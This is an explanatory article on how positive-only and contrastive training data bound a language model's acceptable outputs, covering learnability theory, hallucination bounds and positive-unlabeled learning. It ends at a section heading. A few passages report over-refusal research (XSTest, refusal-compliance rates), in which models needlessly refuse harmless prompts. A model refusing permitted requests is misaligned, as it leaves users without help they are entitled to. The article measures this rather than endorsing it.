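# Good examples alone or good against bad: how training data sets the limits of acceptable model behaviour

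## The two kinds of training data and what it means to limit behaviour

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Chatbots and coding agents are language models that developers have trained further on examples of how to behave. A developer can use positive-only data, in which every example pairs a prompt with a good response to imitate, or contrastive data, which also marks some responses as bad or as worse than others. Either way, the developer wants to limit the model's behaviour to responses the developer would accept. Training can fail by letting the model still give bad responses or by stopping it from giving good ones, and the choice of data affects both kinds of failure.

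### From next words to whole responses

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", their example model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, computes new probabilities and draws again. Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" then has a probability of 0.77, the continuation "all the" has a probability of about 0.34.

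A model assigns some probability to every possible string of tokens and has no list of permitted responses. Limiting its behaviour can therefore only mean giving very little total probability to unacceptable strings.

The first probabilities come from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text and answers questions only incidentally. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

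Pretraining leaves the model with probabilities for every prompt. These reflect useful knowledge, such as grammar and facts, but also unwanted associations. Jurafsky and Martin mention that a model may learn from its texts to associate professors only with male pronouns. Fine-tuning on the developer's own examples then shifts these probabilities. For prompts that the examples don't cover, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which is why this inherited behaviour is called the pretraining prior. Lambert describes fine-tuning as drawing out abilities that the base model already has, though he expects this view to hold only for lighter training than the leading laboratories now do.

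### One prompt in each format

Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a guide to the company's widely used training library, uses the unfinished sentence "The sky is" to show what the data look like. The table adapts that example.

| Format | Example for the prompt "The sky is" | What the example marks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | "blue." | A response to imitate |
| Single response with a label | "green.", labelled false | A response to avoid |
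| Preference pair | chosen "blue.", rejected "green." | One response as better than the other |

A dataset of demonstrations alone is positive-only, and the datasets in the other two rows are contrastive. Each format has its own training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of demonstrated responses, unlikelihood training lowers the probability of specified bad ones, and direct preference optimization (DPO) widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses.

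A preference pair shows that one answer is better than another, but not that the better one is good. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a pair from a well-known dataset in which someone asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. Both answers are bad. The rejected one just says yes, and the chosen one claims not to know and then says, falsely, that Americans call all bottled foods smoothies. Lambert makes the more general point that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and that a model can learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong. A careful demonstration therefore gives an example within the limits of acceptable behaviour, whereas a pair indicates a direction for improvement, and both its answers may fall outside those limits. Developers could ask annotators for absolute scores instead, but they usually train on rankings. Pairs also have a practical advantage,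 because people and models find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

Negative examples, which are responses labelled as bad, vary in how close they come to being right. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, paired each school science question with several wrong answers, some closer to right than others. For "Which substance is a compound?" the right answer is table salt. "Salt water" is a near miss, a bad response that closely resembles a good one. "Reduce the energy requirements" comes from another science question and does not fit this one, and "is playing the piano" comes from a different test.

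It also matters who wrote the response. A sample is on-policy if it comes from the model being trained, at its current stage, and off-policy if it comes from a person, another model or a much earlier version. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for samples from the same family of models. On-policy samples show what the model is likely to produce, whereas training on an off-policy negative example may discourage a response the model would almost never have written. Demonstrations do not need to be on-policy in the same way, because they are often meant to show a base model a kind of response it does not yet give.

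### The acceptable set and the two ways to miss it

The acceptable set for a prompt is every response the developer would accept. Even "The sky is" has many acceptable completions, such as "blue", "overcast", "clear tonight" and "full of starlings", and nobody could list all the acceptable responses to a request for a story. Each demonstration shows one member of the set, and most members appear in no example, so any limit the model learns must come from generalisation.

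*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines validity and diversity mathematically. Validity is the total probability that the model gives to V, the set of valid responses. Diversity is e^H / |V|, where |V| is the number of valid responses and H is the entropy of the model's distribution over valid responses only. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread, and e^H can be read as the number of valid responses the model effectively uses. Diversity is 1 if the model uses all of them equally and close to 0 if it uses one out of many. The definition assumes that all valid responses are equally welcome and that every response is clearly either valid or invalid. Both assumptions often fail in practice, but validity and diversity are still the right quantities to distinguish.

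False acceptance is the probability that the model gives to responses outside the acceptable set, which equals one minus validity. Small errors at each step add up over a long response. If 1 per cent of the probability at every step goes to tokens from which no acceptable response can follow, a response of 200 tokens stays acceptable only about 13 per cent of the time. False rejection is the opposite error, in which the model avoids responses inside the set. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) uses the corresponding terms *precision*, the share of generated samples that are plausible, and *recall*, the share of plausible texts that the model covers.

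For safety, researchers usually measure the two errors as rates over prompts. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines the harmful compliance rate as the share of harmful prompts that draw unsafe content from the model, and the over-refusal rate as the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Strictly, a needless refusal is both errors at once, because the refusal is itself an unacceptable response. It counts here as false rejection because the model withholds every acceptable response from the user.

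Across 21 models with downloadable weights, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the rate of refusing harmless prompts and the rate of complying with harmful ones (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26 per cent of harmless prompts and complied with 29.71 per cent of harmful ones. Airavata-7B did badly on both, at 40.70 and 11.70 per cent, and Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, at 0.80 and 0.16 per cent. A low rate of one error is therefore no evidence about the other, and a developer does not have to accept more of one to get less of the other. But the models come from different makers and differ in many ways besides their data, so the correlation does not show whether further training of a single model would reduce one error while increasing the other.

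The harmful compliance figures are less reliable than the over-refusal figures. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, whose verdicts were stable on over-refusal but varied substantially on harmful compliance. Part of the problem is that a response can fail to refuse without really helping. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) labels refusal and harm separately for this reason, but its harmful label still covers responses that only repeat the request.

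Rates of this kind also count only what the model happens to produce during the test. A more sensitive check on false acceptance is to write down known bad answers and measure the probability the model assigns to each. Hamdan and Yuret tracked these probabilities throughout training for their right, near-miss, irrelevant and unrelated answers. The method detects that a near miss is becoming more likely before it appears in any sample, but it covers only the bad answers that someone thought to write down.

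Refusal rates also don't capture one form of false rejection, in which a model answers every harmless question acceptably but gives only a handful of the acceptable answers. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) measures this on 22 tasks, each with many correct answers that a program can check. Each model answers a prompt 100 times, and the score is the number of distinct correct answers. Instruction-tuned models, which are fine-tuned to follow requests, were right more than 70 per cent of the time but gave fewer than 30 distinct correct answers when the prompt included a few examples.

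Measures of diversity should count only correct answers, because otherwise a model can raise its score by writing nonsense. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) found a base model 3.15 times as diverse as its fine-tuned counterpart, whose quality was 5.95 times as high, but it measured diversity over all outputs, good and bad. These measures also need a baseline, because answers to the same prompt have things in common anyway. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a prominent claim that language models all write alike and found that this explained much of the measured similarity, though some of the effect remained after correcting for it.

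### Contrast between responses, contrast between prompts

A preference pair contains two different responses to the same prompt. Data can also contain prompts that are worded almost alike but call for different responses. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe prompts made by minimal edits, such as one about how to kill a person. The test needs both sets because a model that complies with everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts, while the unsafe prompts alone would not show that a model is useless because it refuses everything.

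Training data can pair prompts as XSTest does, which makes it harder to tell positive-only data from contrastive data. Suppose a developer demonstrates a helpful answer to the Python question and a refusal of the other. The data are positive-only, because both responses are good ones to imitate and nothing marks any response as bad. They still show where helpful answers should give way to refusals. Jurafsky and Martin print a demonstration of this sort, a polite refusal to explain how to obtain someone's social security number. The two demonstrations do not show whether other answers to either prompt are good or bad, such as a fluent but wrong answer to the Python question, because that requires contrast between responses.

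### Five responses to one prompt

In a simplified example of the difficulty, a model has only five possible responses to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" The probabilities are those it assigns before fine-tuning.

| | Response | Status | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Air scatters blue light more than red light." | Good and demonstrated | 0.30 |
| B | "Short wavelengths bounce around the atmosphere most, and those look blue." | Good but never shown | 0.20 |
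| C | "Air scatters red light more than blue light." | Near miss | 0.30 |
| D | "Someone painted it." | Plainly bad | 0.15 |
| E | "Sky the of of blue why." | Gibberish | 0.05 |

The acceptable set is A and B. Validity is 0.50, so false acceptance is also 0.50. Diversity is 0.98 because A and B receive nearly equal shares of the set's total.

No cutoff on probability will separate the good responses from the bad here. Keeping the two most likely responses keeps A and C, and any cutoff low enough to include B also includes C. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found the same pattern in 14 real language models. Valid and invalid next tokens were mixed together in the ranking, so every cutoff either excluded valid tokens or admitted invalid ones. Because a sampling rule can't use the model's own probabilities to tell good from bad, training has to change those probabilities.

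What training changes directly is the scores underneath. A network gives each candidate a score called a logit, which can be any number, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of candidate i, and the sum runs over all candidates. In a real model the candidates are tokens, but the toy case treats whole responses as candidates. Every probability is above zero and they sum to one, so one response can become more probable only if others become less probable. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) uses this to explain why SFT on a good response reduces the model's confidence in all the others.

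Suppose training raises the logit of A by 1 and leaves the other four unchanged. A's term in the sum grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, and the new probabilities are A 0.54, B 0.13, C 0.20, D 0.10 and E 0.03. Validity rises from 0.50 to 0.67, but diversity falls to 0.82. B loses a third of its probability, the same proportion as C, so C is still 1.5 times as likely as B. If training instead lowers only C's logit, the probabilities of A, B, D and E all grow by the same factor, so gibberish also becomes more likely.

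In a real network, the logits do not move independently, because all responses depend on the same weights, and similar responses depend on them in similar ways. A and C begin with the same two words and use the same vocabulary, so a change intended for one can easily affect the other. B is just as good as A but is worded quite differently. In this case, similarity to the demonstration is a poor guide to whether a response is acceptable, and the demonstration alone provides little other information. Which data would lower the probability of C and D without also lowering that of B?

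## What can be learned in principle from good examples alone

A demonstration of answer A, that air scatters blue light more than red, doesn't show whether C, the same sentence with the colours swapped, is also acceptable. In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied mathematically whether a learner that sees only members of a set can work out which set it is. Usually it cannot, so more demonstrations may not settle whether C is acceptable. But a learner can produce good responses without knowing the whole set, and it can learn more if it knows how someone chose the examples.

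### The guess that is too large

In Gold's model, a language is any set of strings. The learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the target. A teacher shows members of the target one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats. The teacher must eventually show every member and may never show anything else. After each example the learner names a candidate, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right. The learner identifies the target in the limit if, from some point on, every guess is correct. In fine-tuning, the acceptable set would be the target and the demonstrations would be the examples.

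*Unsupervised Language Acquisition* (Clark, 2001) reports Gold's best-known negative result, that no learner can identify every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. To see why, suppose a developer either accepts any reply up to some maximum number of words or sets no limit. The possible rules are "at most 1 word", "at most 2 words" and so on, plus "no limit".

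Without the last candidate, the task is easy, because the learner can guess that the limit is the length of the longest reply so far. If the limit is 50 words, a 50-word reply eventually turns up, and the guess is right from then on.

Adding "no limit" as a possible target makes the task impossible. The teacher shows one-word replies until the learner guesses "at most 1 word", which it must do eventually or it would fail when the limit really is one word. The teacher then shows replies of up to two words until the learner guesses "at most 2 words", and continues in the same way with longer replies, filling in any shorter ones still missing. If the learner never makes the matching guess at some length, it fails when that length is the limit. If it always makes the matching guess, it sees replies of every length, so the target is "no limit", yet it keeps guessing finite limits forever. The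 same argument works for any infinite language if the teacher adds its members one by one.

Good examples alone can show a learner that it rejects too much, but not that it accepts too much. If the real limit on a reply is 50 words and the learner guesses 40, the first acceptable 45-word reply shows that the guess is too low. If the learner guesses that there is no limit, every acceptable reply fits that guess, and only a reply marked as too long could reveal the mistake.

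Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which collections of languages escape the problem. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, state her condition as follows. Every candidate Lᵢ must have a finite "tell-tale" set Tᵢ ⊆ Lᵢ such that, for every j,

if Tᵢ ⊆ Lⱼ, then Lⱼ is not a proper subset of Lᵢ.

In words, each candidate needs a finite sample of its members that no smaller candidate inside it fully contains. Once the learner has seen this sample, called a tell-tale, it can guess Lᵢ without risk of guessing too large. "No limit" has no tell-tale, because any finite sample has a longest reply, and a limit at that length fits the whole sample. The multiples of an unknown whole number satisfy the condition. Any candidate that contains 6 contains every multiple of 6, so 6 alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, and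 the learner can guess that the unknown number is the smallest it has seen.

### Checking a model is as hard as finding the set

Instead of identifying the acceptable set, a developer might settle for checking whether a given model ever produces anything outside it. Karbasi and colleagues study a detector that receives members of the acceptable set one by one and can check, for any string, whether the model can produce it. The detector must eventually settle on the right answer as to whether all the model's possible outputs lie inside the set.

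They prove that such a detector exists exactly when the collection is identifiable. One direction is straightforward, since a detector that has identified the target can compare the model's outputs with it. For the other direction, the learner pretends that each candidate language is the output of some model and runs the detector on it. The good examples eliminate candidates that lack some member of the target, and the detector eliminates those that go beyond it. The first candidate to survive both tests is the target. A working detector would thus supply the very correction that good examples cannot, so it cannot exist for a collection that fails Angluin's condition. (The paper gives the multiples of an unknown number as an impossible case, but by its own theorem detection is possible there.)

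With labelled negatives, detection becomes possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose members can be put in a numbered list. The teacher now labels every possible string, inside and outside the target. The detector flags the model as soon as it finds a string labelled bad that the model can produce. If such a string exists, the detector will eventually see its label. This procedure doesn't use the good examples, but it requires every bad string to be labelled eventually. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a practical detector would need.

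### Staying inside without finding the edge

A language model has to produce acceptable responses, but it does not have to name the acceptable set or judge other models. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept Gold's setting and changed only the task. After each example, the learner must output a new string, and from some point on every output must belong to the target language. They proved that a single algorithm can do this for every countable collection of infinite languages, using good examples alone.

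One of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples uses evenly spaced sequences of whole numbers, some with a first number and some running on in both directions. Suppose the learner is given 7 and 10. The target sequence must also contain 13, 16, 19 and so on, so the learner can keep producing valid numbers forever, but it cannot determine whether 4 or 8 belongs. They show that no learner can identify every sequence in this collection, yet two examples are enough to generate new members of any of them.

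Their general algorithm has to work without such a pattern. Going down the list and dropping each candidate that an example contradicts would fail for Gold's reason, because the learner gets stuck on the first candidate that is too large. The algorithm instead looks for what Kleinberg and Mullainathan call critical candidates, which fit all the examples so far and lie inside every earlier candidate on the list that also fits them. Each critical candidate therefore lies inside the ones before it. After finitely many examples, the target becomes critical and stays critical, and every later critical candidate lies inside it. At each step, the algorithm looks at a longer stretch of the list and generates from the last critical candidate it finds. Eventually all its outputs are valid, although it never learns which candidate is the target.

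Generating acceptable examples can be much easier than judging whether an example is acceptable. If the acceptable set is a half-plane, meaning all the points on one side of an unknown straight line, a learner given a few examples can produce new acceptable points forever by choosing points between them. Learning to judge arbitrary points is much harder. B. K. Natarajan's 1987 study of which classes can be learned from positive examples alone showed that half-planes cannot.

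Suppose a million points lie on a circle, and a learner must find a straight line that separates the acceptable points from any bad ones. It sees a thousand points, all acceptable. Since a line can cut off any single unseen point from all the others, these examples fit two possibilities: every point is acceptable, or one unseen point is bad and makes up half of the test cases. If the learner rejects every unseen point and all are acceptable, it is wrong about nearly the whole circle. If it accepts every unseen point and one is bad, it is wrong on half of the test. More good examples don't solve the problem, because a circle can always hold far more points than the learner has seen. Labelled examples drawn from the same cases as the test would quickly solve it, because about half of them would show the bad point if there were one.

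Kleinberg and Mullainathan put no bound on how long their learner may need. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, obtain a bound by restricting how complicated the acceptable set can be. They measure this by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the candidate sets can divide into members and non-members in every possible way, which is 3 for half-planes. If the VC dimension is finite, a learner can keep its false acceptance below a chosen level ε with a number of random good examples roughly proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε. The learner keeps every candidate set that fits the examples, then spreads its probability as widely as it can while placing no more than ε of it outside any one of those sets.

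This guarantee has two limits that matter for fine-tuning. It ensures only that outputs are as varied as those of whoever wrote the examples, which may be far less varied than the acceptable set. It also assumes that the learner can produce any distribution, whereas a network can produce only those its design allows. Wu and colleagues describe a case where the acceptable set could be either of two sets of 100 items. The sets share one item, and the demonstrations only ever show that item. A learner that can produce any distribution can repeat the shared item and never err, but one that has to spread its outputs evenly over one of the sets must guess which, and if it guesses wrong, 99 per cent of its outputs are bad.

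### The price in breadth

Repeating one safe item is an extreme form of a general problem, which is generating only a small part of the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their algorithm may generate from ever thinner parts of the target, and they asked whether any algorithm could avoid this. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) require a generator, as its training set grows, to stop producing anything outside the target and to become able to produce everything inside it. They showed that no generator of the usual kind, which writes one token at a time, can do both if the collection is not identifiable, as most collections are not.

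This is because a program can check whether any given string is a possible output of such a generator. If the possible outputs matched the target exactly, that check would also show which strings lie outside the target, so the generator would in effect describe the boundary of what is acceptable. The learner could then reject candidates that are too large and so identify the target, which Gold's result rules out.

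Kalavasis and colleagues show that the impossibility remains even if the generator may leave out any finite number of acceptable strings, provided its range of outputs eventually stops changing. They report that Kleinberg and Wei later designed an algorithm that leaves out more but produces no unacceptable strings in the limit and still covers a substantial fraction of the target. The loss of breadth can therefore be partial, but good examples alone cannot in general eliminate both unacceptable outputs and omissions.

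Negative examples remove this trade-off. Gold had already shown that a learner given labelled strings from inside and outside the target can identify it in any countable collection. Kalavasis and colleagues turn such a learner into a generator with full validity and full breadth, whose chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of random labelled examples. Negative examples therefore mainly add breadth to generation, since a learner could already avoid bad outputs without them, but only by giving up good ones.

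### When missing examples count as evidence

Gold's teacher may choose the most misleading order of examples. Real examples usually come from a more ordinary process, so what is missing from them can be informative. Clark makes this objection with strings of the letter a. Suppose the target contains only strings of even length, and a learner first guesses that every length is allowed. According to the argument from Gold, the learner can never correct this guess without seeing an odd-length string marked as wrong. Clark replies that every learning algorithm he knows of would correct it without such an example. He also cites a comparison by Geurts: most people know that there are no three-legged animals without ever having been shown one labelled as non-existent.

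Bayesian statistics makes the reasoning exact. Take strings of one to ten letters, so that the "even" set has five members and the "any length" set has ten. If the teacher draws each example at random from the true set, any particular even string has a probability of 1/5 under the first hypothesis and 1/10 under the second. Each even example therefore doubles the odds in favour of "even". After n of them and no odd string, the odds have grown by

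(1/5)ⁿ / (1/10)ⁿ = 2ⁿ.

Ten examples multiply the odds in favour of "even" by 1,024. A learner that began by thinking "any length" 99 times as likely as "even" would then put the probability of "even" at about 91 per cent. This preference for the smallest set that fits the data is called the size principle. The psychologists Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum used it to explain how children can learn what a word covers from a few examples of its use.

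The strength of the evidence depends on how much larger the rival set is. If the rival contains only 1 per cent more strings, each example multiplies the odds by 1.01, and it takes about 700 examples to reach odds of a thousand to one, so small additions to the acceptable set are hard to rule out. In the question about the blue sky, a single random demonstration favours the set of A and B over the set of A, B and C by only 3 to 2. Ten demonstrations for the same prompt would raise that to about 58 to 1, but fine-tuning data often have only one response per prompt, so most of the evidence has to come from generalising from other prompts.

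How much randomness helps in theory depends on what the learner knows about the sampling. Clark presents a result, going back to Horning in 1969, that a learner can identify practically any class of interest with probability one if each candidate language has its own known probabilities and the examples are independent draws. The learner waits until a string would almost certainly have appeared if it belonged to the target language, then treats its absence as evidence that it does not belong. But if the learner does not know the probabilities, random draws do not make any previously unidentifiable collection identifiable, according to a 1988 result by Angluin that Kalavasis and colleagues cite, because a string that has not appeared may simply be rare.

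Demonstrations are closer to Angluin's case. The people who write them follow a style guide, choose the clearest answer they can think of and avoid anything odd, so they don't sample evenly from everything the developer would accept. If nobody on the team would phrase an explanation as B does, with light that bounces around, B will be missing from the data even though it is acceptable. A learner that applied the size principle here would exclude B along with C, avoiding some false acceptance but introducing false rejection.

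### Writing a valid answer and recognising one

A further result puts a number on how errors in generation relate to errors in judgement. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider a model trained only on valid text and compare it with a classifier for the question "Is it valid?" The test for the classifier is an even mixture of valid examples and errors drawn at random. Any language model can serve as such a classifier: it counts a response as valid if the model's probability for it exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Without prompts, the link is

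generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ.

Generation error is false acceptance, and |V| is the number of valid responses. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to responses above the threshold and those responses' share of the training distribution. With prompts, the middle term becomes the largest number of valid responses for any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt.

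A question about somebody's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the model's implicit classifier is wrong 10 per cent of the time and δ is zero, the model must give a wrong date in at least about 19 per cent of its answers (2 × 0.10 − 2/364). Kalai and colleagues derive a more direct estimate for facts with no pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of such questions wrong.

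The labelled errors are used only in the analysis, not in training. The inequality still shows why avoiding bad outputs is hard for a model trained only on good text, because a calibrated model can generate well only if it can also distinguish valid responses from random errors. Two simple models make no errors without this ability. One always answers "I don't know" and the other only repeats its training data, but both are badly calibrated because their outputs do not match the distribution of the text. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual training loss, which rewards assigning probability to observed text, pushes δ towards zero and so steers training away from such models. Like the theorems about breadth, this result links avoiding errors to failing to cover what is valid, though it measures that failure through probabilities.

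The bound gives little information about near misses. Its test draws errors evenly from all possible errors, so a few plausible ones barely affect the classification score. A model could correctly classify thousands of absurd answers to the question about the sky and still give C a high probability.

### From infinite lists to a pretrained model

The theorems about identification concern unlimited time and infinite collections, whereas a real model's responses have a maximum length. If the maximum were 200 tokens, a teacher could in principle show every acceptable response. This is impossible in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length. A proof that some learner must fail on some target also doesn't show that an actual model fails on the targets developers care about.

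A language model gives every string some probability, so it can never be entirely free of errors, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out. The practical concern is therefore how likely errors are. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) define an acceptable set for each prompt and prove that in the worst case every model errs on infinitely many prompts, yet enough correct examples can make the probability of an error as small as one likes.

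The proof uses a program that memorises one acceptable answer for each prompt in its data and returns an empty string for any other prompt. It needs no bad examples, but the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the prompts. Low false acceptance is therefore possible in principle from good examples alone, but this program achieves it without generalising to new prompts or varying its answers.

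Karbasi and colleagues and Kalavasis and colleagues both see their positive theorems about negative examples as support for training on human feedback. However, the theorems assume an unlimited supply of labels, each marking a string as inside or outside the target. A preference dataset contains only comparisons, and a limited number of them. The theorems therefore show that information about what lies outside the target can do something that good examples cannot, but not that any particular set of preference pairs contains enough of that information.

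The largest difference from Gold's setting is pretraining. Gold's learner starts with a bare list of candidates, while a pretrained model already assigns some responses much higher probability than others. Its training text also includes corrected homework, bug reports and arguments in which people call each other's statements false, all of which provide a good deal of negative evidence. Demonstrations may then only have to indicate which familiar kind of behaviour the developer wants. This can work very well where the pretraining prior already separates good responses from bad ones. It does not work well in the sky example, because A and C start out equally likely.

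## One-class and positive-unlabeled learning: drawing a boundary without labelled bad examples

A developer who has only good examples can still train a classifier, a program that accepts or rejects responses, by making an assumption about the bad ones. One-class classification assumes that bad responses lie far from the good examples. Positive-unlabeled learning adds an unlabelled mix of good and bad responses and needs an estimate of how many of them are good. Such a mix is easy to get from a language model, because some of its own samples are acceptable and others are not. Several training methods therefore contrast demonstrations with the model's own samples, and their results depend heavily on how they treat samples that are already good.

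### The smallest sphere around the examples

One-class methods describe each example by a list of numbers, which makes it a point in space. David Tax and Robert Duin's support vector data description, from 1999, puts the smallest possible sphere around the good points and accepts whatever falls inside. Since a single odd example could make the sphere very large, the method may leave some examples outside at a price. Given n good examples x₁ to xₙ, it chooses a centre a, a radius R and an excess ξᵢ ≥ 0 for each example so as to minimise

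R² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ.

The excess is how far an example's squared distance from the centre exceeds R², and it is zero for examples inside the sphere. The parameter C sets the penalty for leaving examples outside, so it controls the balance between keeping the sphere small and rejecting known good examples. Suppose k examples are outside. Shrinking R² by a tiny amount lowers the first term by that amount and raises the second by kC times as much, so shrinking lowers the total only while k is below 1/C. With 1,000 examples and C = 0.02, at most 50 end up outside.

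The one-class support vector machine, which Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues published in 2001, uses a plane instead of a sphere. It first transforms each example x into a point φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions. It then looks for the plane that separates the good points from the origin and lies as far from the origin as possible, by minimising

½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

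Here w gives the direction of the plane and ρ its offset. The classifier accepts x if w·φ(x) is at least ρ. The parameter ν is an upper limit on the share of good examples left on the wrong side. With ν = 0.05 and 1,000 examples, at most 50 can be on the wrong side and the penalty 1/(νn) is 0.02, as before. With the most common transformation, the two methods draw the same boundary.

*One-Class Classification* (2013) surveys work in which engineers applied these methods to machine vibration and network traffic. Later versions cited in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) use neural networks. With all of these methods, a developer can set the rate at which the classifier rejects known good examples, but can't measure how many bad ones it accepts without bad examples to test it on.

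### How the choice of scale moves the boundary

The usual transformation measures the similarity of two examples x and y as exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), where σ is a width the developer chooses. The classifier's score for a new example is a weighted average of its similarities to the good examples. Suppose there are only two good examples, one of 100 words and one of 200, and length is the only feature. Each gets a weight of one half, and the cutoff is the score that these two examples receive.

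With a width of 20 words, the demonstrations score 0.50 and a reply of 150 words scores 0.04, so the classifier rejects it. With a width of 100 words, the demonstrations score 0.80 and the same reply scores 0.88, so the classifier accepts it. The classifier starts accepting the reply at a width of about 45 words. Both boundaries fit both demonstrations, so the good examples provide no basis for choosing between them.

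One-class methods generally accept regions where good examples are dense, and density depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose half of the good replies are spread evenly between 10 and 20 words and half between 100 and 200. When length is measured in words, the short replies are ten times as dense, so a method that has to leave some examples out will drop long ones. On a scale where each doubling of length counts as one step, both groups are about equally dense, and the method no longer favours short replies. Choosing a scale therefore amounts to assuming that bad replies are spread evenly along it.

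For text, the assumption that bad responses are far from good ones fails when a bad response closely resembles a good one. In the blue sky example, if distance is the number of differing words, any sphere around A large enough to include B, which is correct but reworded, also includes C, which is wrong but only swaps the colours. Features that capture meaning might put B closer to A than C is, but only if they already weight the colour swap more heavily than the rewording.

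### Subtracting the good examples from a mixture

Positive-unlabeled learning replaces the assumption about distance with data. It uses labelled positives, which are known to be good, and unlabelled examples, of which an unknown part is good. Let π be the share of positives among the unlabelled examples. If labelled bad examples were available too, a classifier would minimise the risk

π·E_pos[loss(+)] + (1 − π)·E_neg[loss(−)].

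E_pos and E_neg are averages over good and bad examples, loss(+) is the penalty on the classifier's score if the correct label is "good", and loss(−) is the penalty if it is "bad". The second term needs bad examples. But since the unlabelled examples are a mixture,

E_unl[loss(−)] = π·E_pos[loss(−)] + (1 − π)·E_neg[loss(−)].

Solving this for the last term and substituting it into the risk gives

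π·E_pos[loss(+)] + E_unl[loss(−)] − π·E_pos[loss(−)].

This formula penalises the classifier as if every unlabelled example were bad, then subtracts the penalty for the good ones among them. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) credits the formula to earlier work and assumes that π is known.

The same subtraction works for error rates. Suppose a classifier accepts 90 per cent of positives and 70 per cent of unlabelled outputs. If F is its false acceptance rate, here the share of bad outputs that it accepts, then 0.70 = 0.9π + (1 − π)F, so

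F = (0.70 − 0.9π)/(1 − π).

If π is 0.6, the classifier accepts 40 per cent of bad outputs. If π is 0.75, it accepts only 10 per cent. At 0.8 the formula gives −10 per cent, which is impossible, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. The two acceptance rates rule out any π above about 0.78, but the classifier could still be accepting anywhere from 0 to 70 per cent of bad outputs. Statisticians can estimate π from the two collections only if they make a further assumption, such as that some kinds of example are always good.

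A flexible neural network causes another problem. The difference E_unl[loss(−)] − π·E_pos[loss(−)] stands for a penalty on bad examples, so its true value cannot be negative. Its estimate from a finite sample can be. A network with enough parameters can memorise the labelled positives and score them far above everything else. This inflates the amount subtracted and lowers the calculated risk, although the classifier has not become better on new examples. Kiryo and colleagues therefore replace the risk with

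π·E_pos[loss(+)] + max{0, E_unl[loss(−)] − π·E_pos[loss(−)]}.

When the difference falls too far below zero on a batch of training examples, their algorithm takes a step that raises it again.

The correction was tested on separating even from odd handwritten digits, with 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled ones. For comparison, an ordinary classifier was trained on 100 labelled even digits and 50 labelled odd ones. Without the correction, the positive-unlabeled network at first did better on new digits than the ordinary classifier but ended up worse. With it, the network finished with the lowest risk of the three.

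Unlabelled data can thus be worth more than a few labelled bad examples. Kiryo and colleagues cite a theorem under which positive-unlabeled learning has the tighter error bound, for suitable losses and classifiers that are not too flexible, if

π/√n₊ + 1/√n_u < (1 − π)/√n₋,

where n₊, n_u and n₋ are the numbers of positive, unlabelled and negative examples. For the digits, with π about one half, the left side is 0.054 and the right side 0.071. With 100 labelled odd digits instead of 50, the right side would fall to 0.050 and the advantage would go to the labels.

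### Why hand-picked demonstrations break the formula

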